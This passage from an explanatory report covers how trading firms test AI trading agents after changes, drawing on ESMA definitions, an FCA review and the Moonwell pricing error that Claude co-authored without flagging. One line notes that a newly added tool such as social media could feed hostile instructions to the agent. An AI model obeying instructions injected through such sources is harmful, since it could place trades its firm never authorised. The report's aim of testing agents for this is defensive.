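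AI's part in the loss was smaller than many headlines implied. The update's record names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, alongside a human contributor. Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell* concludes that the AI made the error, but its list of Claude's contributions includes only other fixes, such as a test that rejects negative prices, and not the faulty price setting. The evidence shows that Claude worked on the update and did not flag the mistake, but does not establish that it wrote the faulty part.

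GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, and human reviewers also checked the update and missed the error. In the vote, 99.1% were in favour of it. The developer Mikko Ohtamaa argued that an automated test should catch this kind of error whoever writes the code, and that nobody had tested whether the price was sensible. The test for negative prices did not catch the error because $1.12 is positive. A test that compared the new price with the previous day's would have caught it immediately.

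### Which changes restart the count

Moonwell's update was meant to be routine, but it changed where prices came from, and ESMA lists that among the changes that may require a new test. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Firms must approve each material change and record when it happened. The first two columns below come from ESMA, and the others apply its list to the example agent.

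| Type of change | ESMA's examples | For an AI agent | Effect on *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | New model version from the supplier, or an edited prompt | Reset to zero |
| Execution | Order types, order splitting or routing | A new tool for placing orders | Reset to zero |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | More shares on the permitted list | Separate count for the new shares |
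| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic or alerts | A higher position cap | No reset, but test the control again |
| Outside services | Data feeds, providers or access arrangements | A new source of news | Reset to zero if the agent reads it |
| Learning | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | Further training on the agent's own trades | Reset to zero |

Raising the cap must not reset *n*, or the firm would lose its evidence each time it used that evidence to raise the cap. But if the prompt includes the agent's cap, raising the cap also changes the prompt, so the firm should either leave the figure out of the prompt or test the change in advance.

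**A new model version** may arrive without any action by the firm. If the supplier offers both a general model name, which points to the latest version, and a dated name for a fixed version, the firm should use the dated one. It should also save perhaps 200 past situations and run them through the model each morning. If the model's orders suddenly change, the firm should stop the agent and restart the count from the last morning with normal results.

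**Editing the prompt** resets the count, even if the edit is short. In the simulated market described earlier, a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced one model's completed trading by about a fifth. The firm can save time by collecting small edits and testing them together.

**A new tool** can change the agent's behaviour even if it cannot place orders. An agent given access to social media, for instance, could receive hostile instructions from a new source, so the firm should repeat its tests for such instructions and restart the count.

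**Retraining** can alter decisions that have no obvious connection with the new training data, so none of the old record carries over.

**Small changes** are harder to judge because each may seem too minor to test. ESMA warns that repeated recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose that every week the firm adjusts its method of ranking news stories, and each adjustment changes 2% of the agent's orders in the saved situations. After ten weeks, as many as 20% could be different. The firm should therefore compare each adjustment with the last version it fully tested, not with the previous week's version. It might reset *n* when the total difference passes 5%. The firm first needs to run the approved version twice to measure how much the orders vary without any change.

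Some agents keep notes for later sessions, and these can change their behaviour even when nobody has edited anything. The firm should include the notes in the weekly comparison, or delete them each night if the strategy doesn't need them.

The firm can keep trading during a reset by running the new version on paper while the old one continues with real money, then switching when the new version has enough clean orders. With a *B* of $200 and 20 orders a day, the paper run takes 30 trading days. The firm should begin it well before the supplier retires the old version.

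### How trading firms handle changes

The FCA's August 2025 review gives some idea of how established firms manage these problems. The regulator examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. It read each firm's annual self-assessment under RTS 6, asked for more data and met the firms. The review created no new requirements.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. They also released algorithms slowly and in stages, starting with small pilot trades that staff checked closely. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new when they took it into a new market, even after years of use elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep a separate count when the example agent starts trading new shares.

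Most firms had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, and some reviewed past changes to find any that staff had wrongly classed as minor. The example firm could do a similar review by picking a few changes classed as minor each quarter and running the saved situations on the versions of the tool from before and after each change.

Other firms had out-of-date policies, had not written down what counted as a material change, or told the board nothing about new releases. Some tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. Compliance staff at some firms did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It later confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had also used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) with two of them to make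 sure they improved.

The review mostly describes its findings with words such as "some" and "many", so it cannot show how common each weakness is. It also did not measure whether firms with better procedures lost less money.

Its findings on algorithms bought from vendors are the most relevant to AI agents. Firms that used these algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the software. A firm that rents a language model usually knows even less about how its supplier built it, so it needs its own tests to detect when the model has changed.
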